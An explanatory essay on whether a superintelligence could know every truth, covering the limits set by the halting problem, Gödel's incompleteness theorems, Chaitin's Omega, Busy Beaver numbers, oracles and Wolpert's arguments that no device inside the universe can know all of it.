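# Could a superintelligence know everything? The limits of intelligence and the idea of a perfect mind

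## What it would mean to know everything

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human mind. Philosophers and theologians have described a perfect mind as one that knows every truth. Logicians, physicists and philosophers disagree about whether a finite mind could come to know everything by becoming faster, larger or better, partly because they mean different things by "everything".

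The question of whether each possible computer program eventually stops separates the two minds. In its simplest form, a program is a finite table of rules. In a paper of 1936–7, the British mathematician Alan Turing imagined a machine that looks at one square of a long tape, writes a symbol there, moves a square to the left or right, and finds its next step in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* gives some small examples. One machine has two rules: print 0, move right and go to the second rule; print 1, move right and go back to the first. It prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and never stops. Another machine adds numbers, each written with one more stroke than its value so that zero is a single stroke. To add 3 and 4, it starts with four strokes, a gap and five strokes. It erases the first stroke, fills the gap with a new one, goes back to the beginning of the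 row, erases one more stroke and stops. The eight remaining strokes stand for 7.

Anyone can see which of these machines stops, but other programs are harder to judge. One short program starts with a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. From 6 it runs through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 and then stops at 1. Mathematicians still do not know whether it stops from every starting number. There are infinitely many programs, and each one either stops or runs for ever on a given input. A perfect mind would know which happens in every case. No single program can get every case right, by an argument that goes back to Turing, so a mind that works by running a program cannot do so either, however fast it runs.

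### The two minds

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which for him covers social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. Bostrom left open whether it would be a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else, and whether it would have experiences. His later, shorter definition in *Superintelligence* (2009) is a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain.

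Both versions compare a mind only with human minds, so a mind could beat every human at everything and still be ignorant of nearly everything there is to know. Such a mind would also be finite. Bostrom's 1998 paper mentions the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy.

Bostrom's 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, sets out:

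- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best at tasks that split into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, and Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, add that it is at least as fast as a typical human mind.

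The collective form is somewhat at odds with Bostrom's 1998 paper, which did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. He wrote that they can do many things no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A collective would presumably meet that older definition only if its members worked together closely enough to behave as one mind.

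According to Bostrom, the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. If he is right, it matters little in the long run which form comes first. But their equal reach is no evidence that any of them can reach everything.

The idea of a perfect mind is much older and comes from theology. In the eleventh century, Anselm described God as that than which nothing greater can be thought, and later writers in his tradition reasoned that it is better to have knowledge than to lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives the standard definition, that a mind is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. (A proposition is what a statement claims, whatever the language.) Some philosophers add that an omniscient mind must also know which propositions are false. This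 changes nothing, because if a proposition is false, then it is true that it is false, and the standard definition already covers that truth. Philosophers disagree about whether to narrow the definition, for instance by leaving out what people will freely choose to do tomorrow.

The definition doesn't require a perfect mind to think quickly, or to think in steps at all. Thomas Aquinas held that God sees all things together, without deducing conclusions from premises or going from one thing to the next. On any account of how a superintelligence might work, it has to get its answers by observing, remembering or calculating. It is therefore doubtful that a perfect mind is simply the far end of a scale that runs through human minds and superintelligences.

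### What "everything" covers

Taken literally, knowing everything means knowing every truth, including whether each computer program will eventually stop and how many leaves each oak had in the summer of 1700. This is omniscience, and the case against a finite mind achieving it is strongest on this reading.

Someone might ask for less, namely every knowable truth, meaning every truth that some mind could know. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that this would leave some truths out, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* summarises. Suppose one of those oaks had an even number of leaves and nobody ever finds out. Then the sentence "the number of leaves was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true. To know the whole sentence, a person would have to know that the number was even. But then somebody would know that, and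 the second half of the sentence would be false. So the sentence is true, but no mind could know it.

The argument works for any truth that nobody ever knows, so all truths are knowable only if each one is in fact known by someone. Sentences like Fitch's are contrived, and a superintelligence would lose little by not knowing them. But they show that a mind could know everything a mind can know and still not know every truth. It is much harder to say whether any less contrived truth, such as how a particular program behaves, is also beyond every possible mind.

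On the last reading, knowing everything means knowing only the useful truths, meaning all those that bear on some practical aim. A person designing a vaccine needs to know how certain proteins behave but has no use for the trillionth decimal of pi. Much of the writing on AI concerns this reading, even when it doesn't mention it. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines how much more capable than humans AI systems can become and how easily, questions that don't depend on omniscience, and reports that views vary. The halting question also becomes much narrower on this reading, since it covers only programs that someone has a reason to run. Automatic tools have already answered it for some of those programs, showing that certain Windows device-driver routines always finish.

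If "everything" means "everything useful", how much a superintelligence would have to know depends on the aim. A mathematician might want to know, for every program, whether it stops, and no program can work that out in every case. We therefore can't answer "Could a superintelligence know everything useful?" without specifying the aim.

### What would count as closing the gap

The gap between a perfect mind and a given finite mind consists of the truths that only the perfect mind would know. Closing this gap could mean leaving no truth unknown, shrinking the share of truths that remain unknown, or knowing enough for some purpose.

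The counting numbers show how far knowing more is from knowing everything. A mind that has worked out whether each number up to a million is prime could become a thousand times better and cover every number up to a billion, then improve by the same factor again and reach a trillion. However many times it improves like this, it will have covered only finitely many numbers, and infinitely many will remain. If knowing everything means leaving no truth unknown, the mind is no closer to it at a trillion than it was at a million.

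The share of answers the mind knows depends on the range of numbers considered. Any finite stock of answers becomes a share closer and closer to zero as the range grows without limit. But for the numbers up to a trillion, the same mind went from knowing one answer in a million to one in a thousand to all of them. Someone who never deals with numbers above a trillion then has every answer about primes they could use. So the fact that multiplying a finite stock of answers never makes it infinite doesn't settle the practical question.

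The argument also proves less about the strict sense than it appears to, because the imagined mind stored its answers one by one. A single rule can answer infinitely many questions. Anyone who knows that a number is even when its last digit is even has such a rule, and so does a program that tests any number for primality. More impressively, the logician Alfred Tarski published a mechanical procedure in 1948 that settles every one of the infinitely many questions in the elementary geometry of Euclid. A finite mind can hold a rule like this, though it may lack the time or memory to apply it to some enormous case. To show that a finite mind must lack even the method, one needs a class of questions that no finite rule covers. Questions about whether a given program will ever halt form such a class.

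### Machines, proofs and undecidable questions

Turing's adding machine can only add, but he also designed a universal machine, which can run any program given enough time and memory. It reads another machine's rule table from its tape and carries out the rules one at a time. Replacing the adding table with the other table makes it print 0, 1, 0, 1 instead of adding. A laptop is a universal machine, except that its memory can run out.

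Turing gave his machines an endless tape and unlimited time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the tape is endless so that no task counts as impossible merely because the machine ran out of room. Some tasks that a Turing machine can do in theory would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide. The lack of limits makes proofs that a task is impossible stronger, since if a machine with unlimited time and memory can't do it, no computer that people could build can do it either. Most computer scientists also accept Turing's thesis, that whatever anyone can calculate by a fixed step-by-step method, some Turing machine can calculate too.

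A class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers every question in it correctly. "Is this number even?" is decidable, because one program can check the last digit of any number. "Does this program stop on this input?" is undecidable. The term applies only to classes of questions. For any one program and input, the right answer is either "yes" or "no", so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers that question correctly, even if nobody knows which. Undecidability therefore does not show that any particular question is unanswerable, though people who cite it against superintelligence sometimes write as though it did.

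A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof that a program can list and check. A proof in the system is a finite series of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a rule. For example, call the next number after any number its successor, and suppose the axioms include that any number plus 0 is that number, and that *x* plus the successor of *y* is the successor of *x* + *y*. Since 1 is the successor of 0, 1 + 1 is the successor of 1 + 0. And 1 + 0 is 1, so 1 + 1 is the successor of 1, which is 2. A computer can check each step without understanding what a number is.

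A statement is independent of a formal system if the system can neither prove nor refute it. For example, Euclid's geometry has an axiom that through a point off a given line runs exactly one line that never meets the first. Without that axiom, the statement it makes is independent of the remaining axioms, because they hold both on a flat surface, where the statement is true, and in a certain curved geometry, where it is false. Restoring the axiom makes the statement provable in one line, so independence is always relative to a system. In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some statement independent, and that this remains true after adding any axioms that a program can list, as long as the system stays consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* warns against the common misunderstanding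 that he had found truths that no one can prove in any system. Logicians often call independent statements "undecidable" too, but they also use that word for a whole class of questions that no single program can answer, and the two meanings are easily confused.

### The main views

Some hold that logic prevents a finite mind from knowing everything. Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, notes that if we accept Turing's thesis, the results about what no machine can compute can be read as absolute limits on computing agents. The physicist David Wolpert uses a formal model of observation and prediction to argue that nothing inside the universe can know all of it, however much computing power it has. Others, including the philosopher Patrick Grim, deny that a perfect mind is possible at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grim argues that there is no set of all truths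 for such a mind to know. Alvin Plantinga replies that knowing all truths does not require a set of them.

The remaining views are about how minds compare with one another. The physicist David Deutsch thinks that people can already understand anything that can be explained, so a greater mind could surpass ours only in speed and memory. Others think that greater minds can differ in kind, as human minds seem to differ from those of other animals, and can do work that a human could not do even with unlimited time. A third view is that a mind slightly better than a human's could learn all the useful truths, so a perfect mind would have little practical advantage over a very good finite one.

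## The view that no finite increase in intelligence reaches all truths

On this view, a superintelligence that became a million times faster, larger or better informed would still miss infinitely many truths. The argument combines mathematics that few people dispute with the premise that some program could work out whatever a finite mind can. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) make this premise explicit in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems that limit AI, where they assume that intelligent behaviour which can achieve its goals is computable.

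### Why no program decides halting

Suppose someone claims to have written a program, H, that settles every halting question. A user gives H the text of a program and an input for it, and H eventually prints the correct answer, either "stops" or "runs for ever".

A programmer could use H as a part of another program, D. D takes the text of a program as its input and then does the following:

1. It uses H to work out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
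2. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops.

There is nothing improper about giving a program its own text. A program that counts letters can count the letters in itself.

When D runs on its own text, it loops for ever if H prints "stops", and it stops if H prints "runs for ever". H is wrong in both cases. Since H can give no other answer, no such program can exist.

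The proof also shows how to construct, for any real candidate for H, a question that the candidate either gets wrong or never answers. A candidate that never makes a mistake must run for ever on the question about D without printing an answer, and D, which waits for that answer, runs for ever too. So anyone who knows that the candidate makes no mistakes can work out that D runs for ever, although the candidate can't.

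Each candidate also fails on infinitely many questions. Suppose one never made a mistake and failed to answer only fifty. Another program could look up the right answers to those fifty in a table and otherwise do what the candidate does. That program would settle every halting question, which is impossible. The argument holds even if nobody knows what to write in the table, because the proof rules out the program's existence and not just our ability to find it.

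Speed and memory appear nowhere in this argument. A faster computer would print H's wrong answer sooner.

### From halting to Gödel's theorem

The halting result gives a shorter proof of the incompleteness theorem than Gödel's own, though it still uses his discovery that numbers can stand for texts. If a program stops, the full record of its run is a finite text, so a single number can stand for it. The claim that a given program stops on a given input is therefore equivalent to a claim of arithmetic, that a number with certain properties exists.

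Suppose that a formal system proved every truth of arithmetic and nothing false. A computer could then find out whether any given program stops by going through all strings of symbols in order of length until it found a proof in the system that the program stops or a proof that it doesn't. One of these statements is true, so the system proves it and the search eventually finds the proof. But no program can determine, for every program, whether it stops, so a formal system that proves nothing false must leave some truth of arithmetic unproved.

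(This version assumes that the system proves nothing false. Gödel's own method, after an improvement by J. Barkley Rosser in 1936, needs only the weaker assumption that the system is consistent.)

If a program stops, a system with basic arithmetic can prove it by setting out the run step by step. So the only truths about halting that the system cannot prove are that certain programs run for ever.

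More generally, no program can list all the truths of arithmetic and nothing false. A program could easily list all the truths by printing every sentence of arithmetic, true or false, or avoid falsehoods by printing only "1 + 1 = 2". The limit applies to any method of producing the list, including reasoning from axioms, looking for patterns in numbers, learning from a library or repeatedly rewriting itself, as long as a program could carry out the whole process.

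Any given truth can be built into a program, so no truth is beyond all programs. But the view requires only the weaker claim that each program misses some truths, because a superintelligence, however good, would still be one particular mind, with its own set of truths that it misses.

### Counting the digits of Omega

We might expect a larger mind to reach more truths, even if it can't reach all of them. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number, Omega, for which we can say how much progress is possible.

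Omega is the probability that a program for a universal machine stops if its digits are chosen by coin toss. Each program is a string of 0s and 1s that indicates where it ends. A particular three-digit program comes up with probability 1/8, so if it stops, it contributes 1/8 to Omega. A ten-digit program that stops contributes 1/1,024. In base two, Omega is an endless string of 0s and 1s.

The first 1,000 digits of Omega would be enough to work out which programs of up to 1,000 digits ever stop. Someone who knew these digits could run all programs, giving each a turn, and add up the contributions of those that stop. Eventually the total would reach the number given by the first 1,000 digits. Any program of up to 1,000 digits still running at that point would never stop, because if it did, its contribution would take the total above Omega.

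No program much shorter than 1,000 digits can produce the first 1,000 digits of Omega, because they contain so much information. *From Philosophy to Program Size*, a set of Chaitin's lectures, extends this to proofs. A formal system can settle at most *n* + *c* digits of Omega, where *n* is the system's complexity (roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that lists its theorems) and *c* is a constant that depends on the choice of universal machine. Chaitin wrote out one universal machine in full, and he gives its *c* as 7,581 in *How to Run Algorithmic Information Theory on a Computer*.

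For this machine, a system of a million bits can settle at most 1,007,581 digits of Omega, and a system a million times larger can settle at most 1,000,000,007,581. Both systems leave infinitely many digits unsettled.

These figures are upper limits, and a system may do much worse. The standard axioms of set theory, ZFC, are strong enough for nearly all the mathematics people do. Yet *From Heisenberg to Goedel via Chaitin* reports that Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC cannot determine even one digit of Omega, assuming that what ZFC proves about arithmetic is true.

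The comparison overstates what a mind gains from computing power alone, because the bits in Chaitin's theorem measure the information in the axioms. Running the same program on a computer a million times larger doesn't change the limit. To raise it, the mind has to acquire true information that its old axioms don't imply.

Chaitin draws from this the sweeping conclusion that any formal system captures only "an infinitesimal part of the richness of pure mathematics" (quoted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). The theorem itself is only about the digits of one number, and the trillionth digit has no obvious use. But the early digits would be extremely useful, because short programs can search for counterexamples to famous conjectures, and knowing whether such a program stops would settle the conjecture.

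### Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, show how small a Turing machine can be and still raise these hard questions. A machine's size is its number of states, and each state has one rule for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1. The *n*th Busy Beaver number, BB(*n*), is the largest number of steps that any machine with *n* states takes before stopping when it starts on a tape of 0s. Machines that run forever are excluded. For two states, the number is 6.

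Anyone who knew BB(*n*) could settle the halting question for every *n*-state machine that starts on such a tape, by running it for BB(*n*) steps. If it hasn't stopped by then, it never will. So no program can calculate BB(*n*) for every *n*. In *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, Aaronson proves that BB(*n*) eventually outgrows any function a program can calculate.

The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the search for the fourth "entirely hopeless", and in 1990 Allen Brady, who had found it, predicted that nobody would ever prove the fifth. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved that it is 47,176,870. Their proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Most of the work went into writing programs that each recognise some kinds of endless behaviour, since no single program can recognise them all. These programs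 failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen takes more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it settles into a repeating loop. Coq, a program that checks proofs, verified the whole proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating it for another checker, Lean, in July 2026 with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude.

The sixth number is far larger. If N is the value of a tower of 65,536 2s (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on), the sixth number is greater than a tower of N 2s. Nobody knows its exact value. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) report in *At the Limits of Computability* that 1,094 six-state machines remained unresolved in August 2026.

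One of these machines, Antihydra, in effect keeps two numbers, which start at 0 and 4. If the second number is even, the machine adds 2 to the first number and replaces the second with one and a half times itself plus 2. If the second number is odd, the machine subtracts 1 from the first and replaces the second with another number about one and a half times as large. It stops if it has to subtract when the first number is already 0. The first five pairs are 0 and 4, 2 and 8, 4 and 14, 6 and 23, and 5 and 36. If odd and even numbers keep turning up about equally often, the first number will tend to grow and the machine will probably never stop, but nobody has proved that it never stops.

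Dos Santos and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, built an AI system that looks for descriptions of this kind. It found and proved new ones for eleven six-state machines, but nobody yet knows whether those machines stop. The researchers remark that, however sophisticated AI becomes, for any given algorithm the Busy Beaver numbers will still pose problems it can't solve. This is true, but it doesn't mean that the sixth number is one of those problems, and the two failed predictions are a reason not to assume so.

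If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove the value of BB(*n*) for every *n*. Suppose a machine with *n* states goes through all the proofs in ZFC and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. The machine never stops, but ZFC can't prove this, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency. ZFC therefore can't prove the value of BB(*n*) either, since it could then prove that the machine never stops by showing that it is still running after BB(*n*) steps.

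Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC can't settle, with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists much smaller ones, with the record falling to 432 states in August 2025 and 215 on 21 October 2026. The wiki is a community project, but its entry for the 215-state machine, by Vladimir Reshetnikov, links to a proof that a computer can check. So, if ZFC proves nothing false about arithmetic, it can't prove the value of the 215th Busy Beaver number or any later one. It can prove the values of the first five, and Aaronson conjectures that it already fails at the 20th.

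Much of ordinary mathematics lies in the same range. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that tests the even numbers in turn and stops if it finds an exception. Knowing BB(25) would therefore settle the conjecture in principle, but no one could run the machine for that many steps.

### Adding axioms

People who trust ZFC will conclude that the 215-state machine runs for ever, even though ZFC can't prove it. If they add "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom, the new system can prove that the machine runs for ever. The new system can't prove its own consistency, so they can add that as another axiom, and so on. A superintelligence could presumably do the same, and would be better than us at judging which axioms to add.

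Turing studied such series of systems in 1939. After infinitely many additions, we can combine all the axioms into one system and keep adding from there. Turing labelled the stages with ordinals, numbers that continue counting beyond all the finite numbers. He showed that every true statement of the form "this program runs for ever" has a proof at some stage, if we choose the stages well.

In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman extended this to every truth of arithmetic. At each stage he added a stronger kind of axiom, under which a number has any property the system proves it has. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) notes that Turing had expected a weaker version of this axiom, covering one sentence at a time, to be enough, and that Feferman proved him wrong.

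Feferman's theorem seems to refute the view that some truths always remain out of reach, but the difficulty is in choosing the stages. A stage with infinitely many predecessors needs a program to list them, and such programs are the labels, or notations, for the ordinals. To prove that some program P runs for ever, Turing chose a notation that keeps checking whether P has stopped. While P runs, the notation lists the stages in the normal way. If P ever stopped, the notation would also list a stage built on top of the whole list. The system that pools all the listed stages would then prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The next stage has an axiom that the pooled system is consistent, so it can prove that P never stops.

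The proof is correct, but we learn nothing from it, because we can't know that the notation is valid unless we already know that P runs for ever. Feferman's proof uses the same trick, and *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that he emphasised how little the results show about what people can come to know. Some single paths through the notations lead to every truth of arithmetic, but none of them can be defined even in a language considerably richer than that of arithmetic.

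Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that adding the next axiom is mechanical, but no program can recognise in every case which notations are valid. Turing called the ability to recognise valid notations "intuition" and the ability to follow the rules "ingenuity". A superintelligence might have much better intuition than we do, and so reach many more truths this way. But if its intuition also comes from a program, that program and the axioms it picks form one larger program, and the original theorem applies to that. Aaronson makes the same point about Busy Beaver numbers. Even if some reasonable extension of ZFC settles each number, there can't be a systematic way to find the extensions, because a program could follow it and calculate every Busy Beaver number, which is impossible.

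### Coins, oracles and probabilities

A mind might instead get outside help. The simplest kind is randomness, since a program that tosses coins can do things that no fixed program would do. Suppose such a program answered every halting question correctly with a probability of at least two-thirds. An ordinary program could then try all possible sequences of tosses, from shortest to longest, until sequences with a combined probability of more than half had led to the same answer. That answer would have to be right. The ordinary program would therefore settle every halting question, which no ordinary program can do, so the coin-tossing program is impossible too. A program could still guess some answers correctly by luck, but the chance of guessing the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions is about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>, and the chance of getting all the halting questions right is zero.

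An oracle would help much more. Turing imagined it as a device that answers, in one step, questions that no program can answer in general. Given an oracle for halting, a computer could settle Goldbach's conjecture with one question, since the conjecture is true if the 25-state machine never stops. In the same way, it could find out whether ZFC is consistent.

But the oracle can't always determine whether a program that consults it will stop. The proof is the same as before, except that H and D may now use the oracle too. The halving and tripling program provides an example. The oracle can determine whether it stops from any particular starting number. To find out whether it stops from all of them, someone could write a search that consults the oracle about 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first one from which the program runs forever. Whether this search ever stops is a question about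 a program with an oracle, and in general such questions need a second oracle. Programs that use the second oracle need a third, and so on. Aaronson describes a "super Busy Beaver" function for machines with a halting oracle, which grows faster than any function they can compute. He then defines similar functions for each higher oracle.

So a mind with a halting oracle, or any other oracle in this series, would still miss some truths of arithmetic. Nobody knows how to build even a halting oracle, which would require a physical process that no program could imitate. Whether physics contains undecidable questions is a separate matter.

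Perhaps a mind could rely on probabilities where it lacks certainty. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a program that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises it each day. They treat the probabilities as prices in a betting market. If a statement has a probability of 0.7, a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true costs 0.7. The bettors are all the programs that run reasonably fast. The paper shows how to set the prices so that no bettor can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

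As a result, the probability of each statement converges to a limit, which is 1 if the formal system proves the statement and 0 if the system refutes it. If a fast program can write out a series of provable statements, the market comes to give them high probabilities on time, even when the proofs are too long to find by then. If no fast program can find a pattern in some far-off digits of pi, the market comes to give each possible digit a probability of about one in ten.

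But the probability of an independent statement never reaches 0 or 1. Suppose the market uses ZFC and assigns a probability to the claim that the 215-state machine stops. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never stops, but the probability settles above 0. No program can compute in general how long a probability will take to get close to its final value. The method is also far too slow to use.

A much simpler program eventually settles on the right answer to each halting question. It answers "runs for ever" at the start, and changes this to "stops" if the program it is monitoring stops. It changes each answer at most once, but its user can never tell which "runs for ever" answers are final. If knowledge requires some way of telling a final answer from a provisional one, a mind that worked like this would eventually have the right answer to each halting question and still not know many of those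 answers.

### Whether humans escape the limit

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem doesn't limit people as it limits machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument. Gödel showed how to write, for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, a sentence that is true exactly when the system can't prove it. The system can't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true, and people can see this. Lucas and Penrose concluded that human minds can do something that no program can. If they were right, a superintelligence that runs on a computer would lack an ability that ordinary mathematicians have.

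The usual reply is that people can see that the sentence is true only if they know that the system is consistent. The system can prove that if it is consistent, the sentence is true. People add the belief that it is consistent, which is reasonable for a short list of familiar axioms. But a formal system that captured everything a particular mathematician would ever accept would be enormously complicated, and she could not be sure that it was consistent, any more than people can be sure that their own reasoning is sound. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley pointed out that Lucas has a similar blind spot. Other people can see that a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, but Lucas can't consistently say so.

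The reply shows that the argument fails, but its conclusion, that human minds can do something no program can, might still be true. Even if it is, that wouldn't mean people could know every truth, since even a mind with an oracle can't.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a more limited result about people and AI systems. They consider a system that either answers a question or says "don't know", and define three properties:

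- The system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct.
- Some group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate.
- The system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. The simplest form of the proof uses a program G that asks the AI system whether G always stops. G loops forever if the system answers yes, and stops otherwise. An accurate system therefore can't answer yes, so G always stops. People who trust the system can use this reasoning to prove that G always stops, but the system can never give that answer.

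The theorem covers systems that use randomness, and the two researchers prove similar results for many other properties of programs, such as whether a program ever does something harmful. They also relax the accuracy requirement so that the system's probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the right ones. For any such system that always finishes its work, there is a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 but for which the system always outputs "don't know".

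Still, the people's advantage is slight. Their proof that G stops assumes that the system is accurate, so it fails if the system isn't. A new version of the system could give the right answer about G, but there would then be another program that the new version couldn't answer correctly, just as there is always another consistency axiom to add. The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, because a system that outdoes people at everything else would fail it by missing one contrived program. Panigrahy and Sharan say that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that they don't mean to show that human reasoning is superior in general.

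They also prove a version with a time limit, in which speed does make a difference. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't stop within *T* steps, assuming the AI system is accurate. The system has to output "don't know" unless it runs for nearly *T* steps. A system that could run a million times as many steps in the same time could handle values of *T* about a million times larger, but the same construction would then produce a problem with a larger *T* that it couldn't finish in time.

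## The view that no mind inside the universe can know all of it

The limits that come from the halting problem apply only to a mind whose work a program could do. Another argument requires only that the mind be part of the universe it is trying to know.

In the early nineteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows, at one moment, every force in nature and the position of everything. If it could do the calculations, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Philosophers call this intellect Laplace's demon. Laplace assumed that the present state of the universe determines every later one. But if the demon is part of that universe, its own calculations are among the events it has to predict.

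### Inference devices

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, considers four ways of getting information about the universe: observing, predicting, remembering and controlling. In each case, someone or something gets ready in a particular way, considers a yes-or-no question and ends up with an answer. An astronomer, for instance, points a telescope at a star, wonders whether it is brighter than last year, and looks. Wolpert calls anything that does this an inference device, and describes it using a set and two functions:

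- *U* is the set of all possible histories of the universe. Each history, *u*, covers everything that happens in all of space and time.
- *X*, the setup function, gives the device's setup in each history. This includes the question it is considering and any preparations, such as pointing the telescope or loading a program.
- *Y*, the conclusion function, gives the device's answer in each history, either yes or no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

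Because the device is part of the universe, a complete history already includes its question and its answer.

Wolpert also treats a fact about the universe, such as the weather at noon in Greenwich, as a function Γ of the history. The device "weakly infers" Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, some setup *x* guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?". This means that in every history *u* where *X*(*u*) = *x*, the answer *Y*(*u*) is yes if Γ(*u*) = γ and no otherwise.

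One of Wolpert's examples is a device that answers, at 11 in the morning, either "Will the sky be cloudy at noon?" or "Will the sky be clear at noon?" The device infers the weather if it answers correctly in every possible history where one of these questions comes up. If in even one of those histories it answers that the sky won't be cloudy at noon and the sky is cloudy, the setup doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

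Wolpert's smallest example has only three histories. He leaves Γ abstract, but we can take it to be the weather:

| History | Setup | Answer | Weather at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | yes | cloudy |
| b | 2 | no | cloudy |
| c | 1 | no | clear |

For the question "Will it be cloudy?", the device needs setup 1, which occurs in histories a and c. It outputs yes in a, where the sky is cloudy, and no in c, where the sky is clear, so both answers are correct. For "Will it be clear?", it needs setup 2, which occurs only in b. There it correctly outputs no, because the sky is cloudy. Each question has a setup in which the device always answers correctly, so the device infers the weather.

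This is a weak kind of forecasting, since with setup 2 the device can only answer no. Wolpert points out that his definition is lax, because a device can meet it even if it is right by accident, as long as the setup guarantees the right answer. This makes his impossibility results stronger, because a device that fails a lax test also fails any stricter version of it. He gives one stricter version, which he calls physical knowledge. To have physical knowledge that the sky is blue, a device must be able to answer yes when asked about blue and no when asked about other colours.

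### The first demon theorem

For every device, there is some fact that it can't infer. We can find one by asking the device, "Is your answer to this question no?" If it answers yes, its answer isn't no, so it is wrong. If it answers no, its answer is no, so the correct answer was yes. The device in the table would get this question wrong in all three histories, so neither setup helps. The proof resembles the halting proof, where D does the opposite of whatever H prints.

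*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) turns this apparent play on words into a question about the physical state of the universe. Suppose the universe is deterministic and different states never merge into one. Let H be the set of states at noon that follow, by the laws of physics, from all the possible states at 11 o'clock in which the demon is thinking "yes". Before 11, someone asks the demon, "Will the universe be outside H at noon?" This question is only about how matter will be arranged at noon. But the universe will be outside H at noon if and only if the demon is not thinking "yes" at 11, so the demon's answer at 11 must be wrong.

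Giving the demon longer to think doesn't help, and neither does telling it the correct answer in advance. The answer "no" is correct only if the demon will be thinking "yes" at 11, so a demon correctly told "no" won't repeat that answer.

The same argument works if we run the laws of physics backwards from 11 o'clock and ask what state the universe was in at dawn. The demon still gets the answer wrong, even though the question is now about the past. So no general-purpose memory or measuring instrument can be infallible either.

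A team of Laplace's demons would have the same limit as a single demon. A second demon could answer the questions that defeat the first, a third could join them, and an overseer could choose which demon answers each question. But the whole team, including the overseer, is also an inference device, so we can defeat it by asking about its own answer.

The theorem assumes almost nothing about physics. It doesn't require chaotic systems, quantum uncertainty or a limit on the speed of light, and the table shows that it applies even in a universe with three possible histories. It also holds no matter how much computing power the demon has. Even a demon with every oracle in Turing's series would fail on at least one yes-or-no question.

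### Two minds that predict each other

A second device might be able to infer the fact that defeats the first. For example, Alice might always be able to tell what Bob will answer. Wolpert's second demon theorem says that Bob then can't always tell what Alice will answer, provided that they are "distinguishable". Two devices are distinguishable if each possible setup of one occurs with each possible setup of the other in at least one history, so neither one's question restricts the other's. Wolpert suggests calling this independence free will, in a limited sense.

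The proof starts by supposing that Alice and Bob can each infer the other's answer. Bob then has a setup in which he correctly answers "Is Alice's answer yes?", so his answer is always the same as hers. Alice has a setup in which she correctly answers "Is Bob's answer no?", so her answer is always the opposite of his. Because Alice and Bob are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history their answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

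Without this condition, Bob and Alice could both always be right. If he asks whether her answer is yes only when she asks whether his is yes, and whether hers is no only when she asks whether his is no, they can give the same answer to the "yes" questions and opposite answers to the "no" questions.

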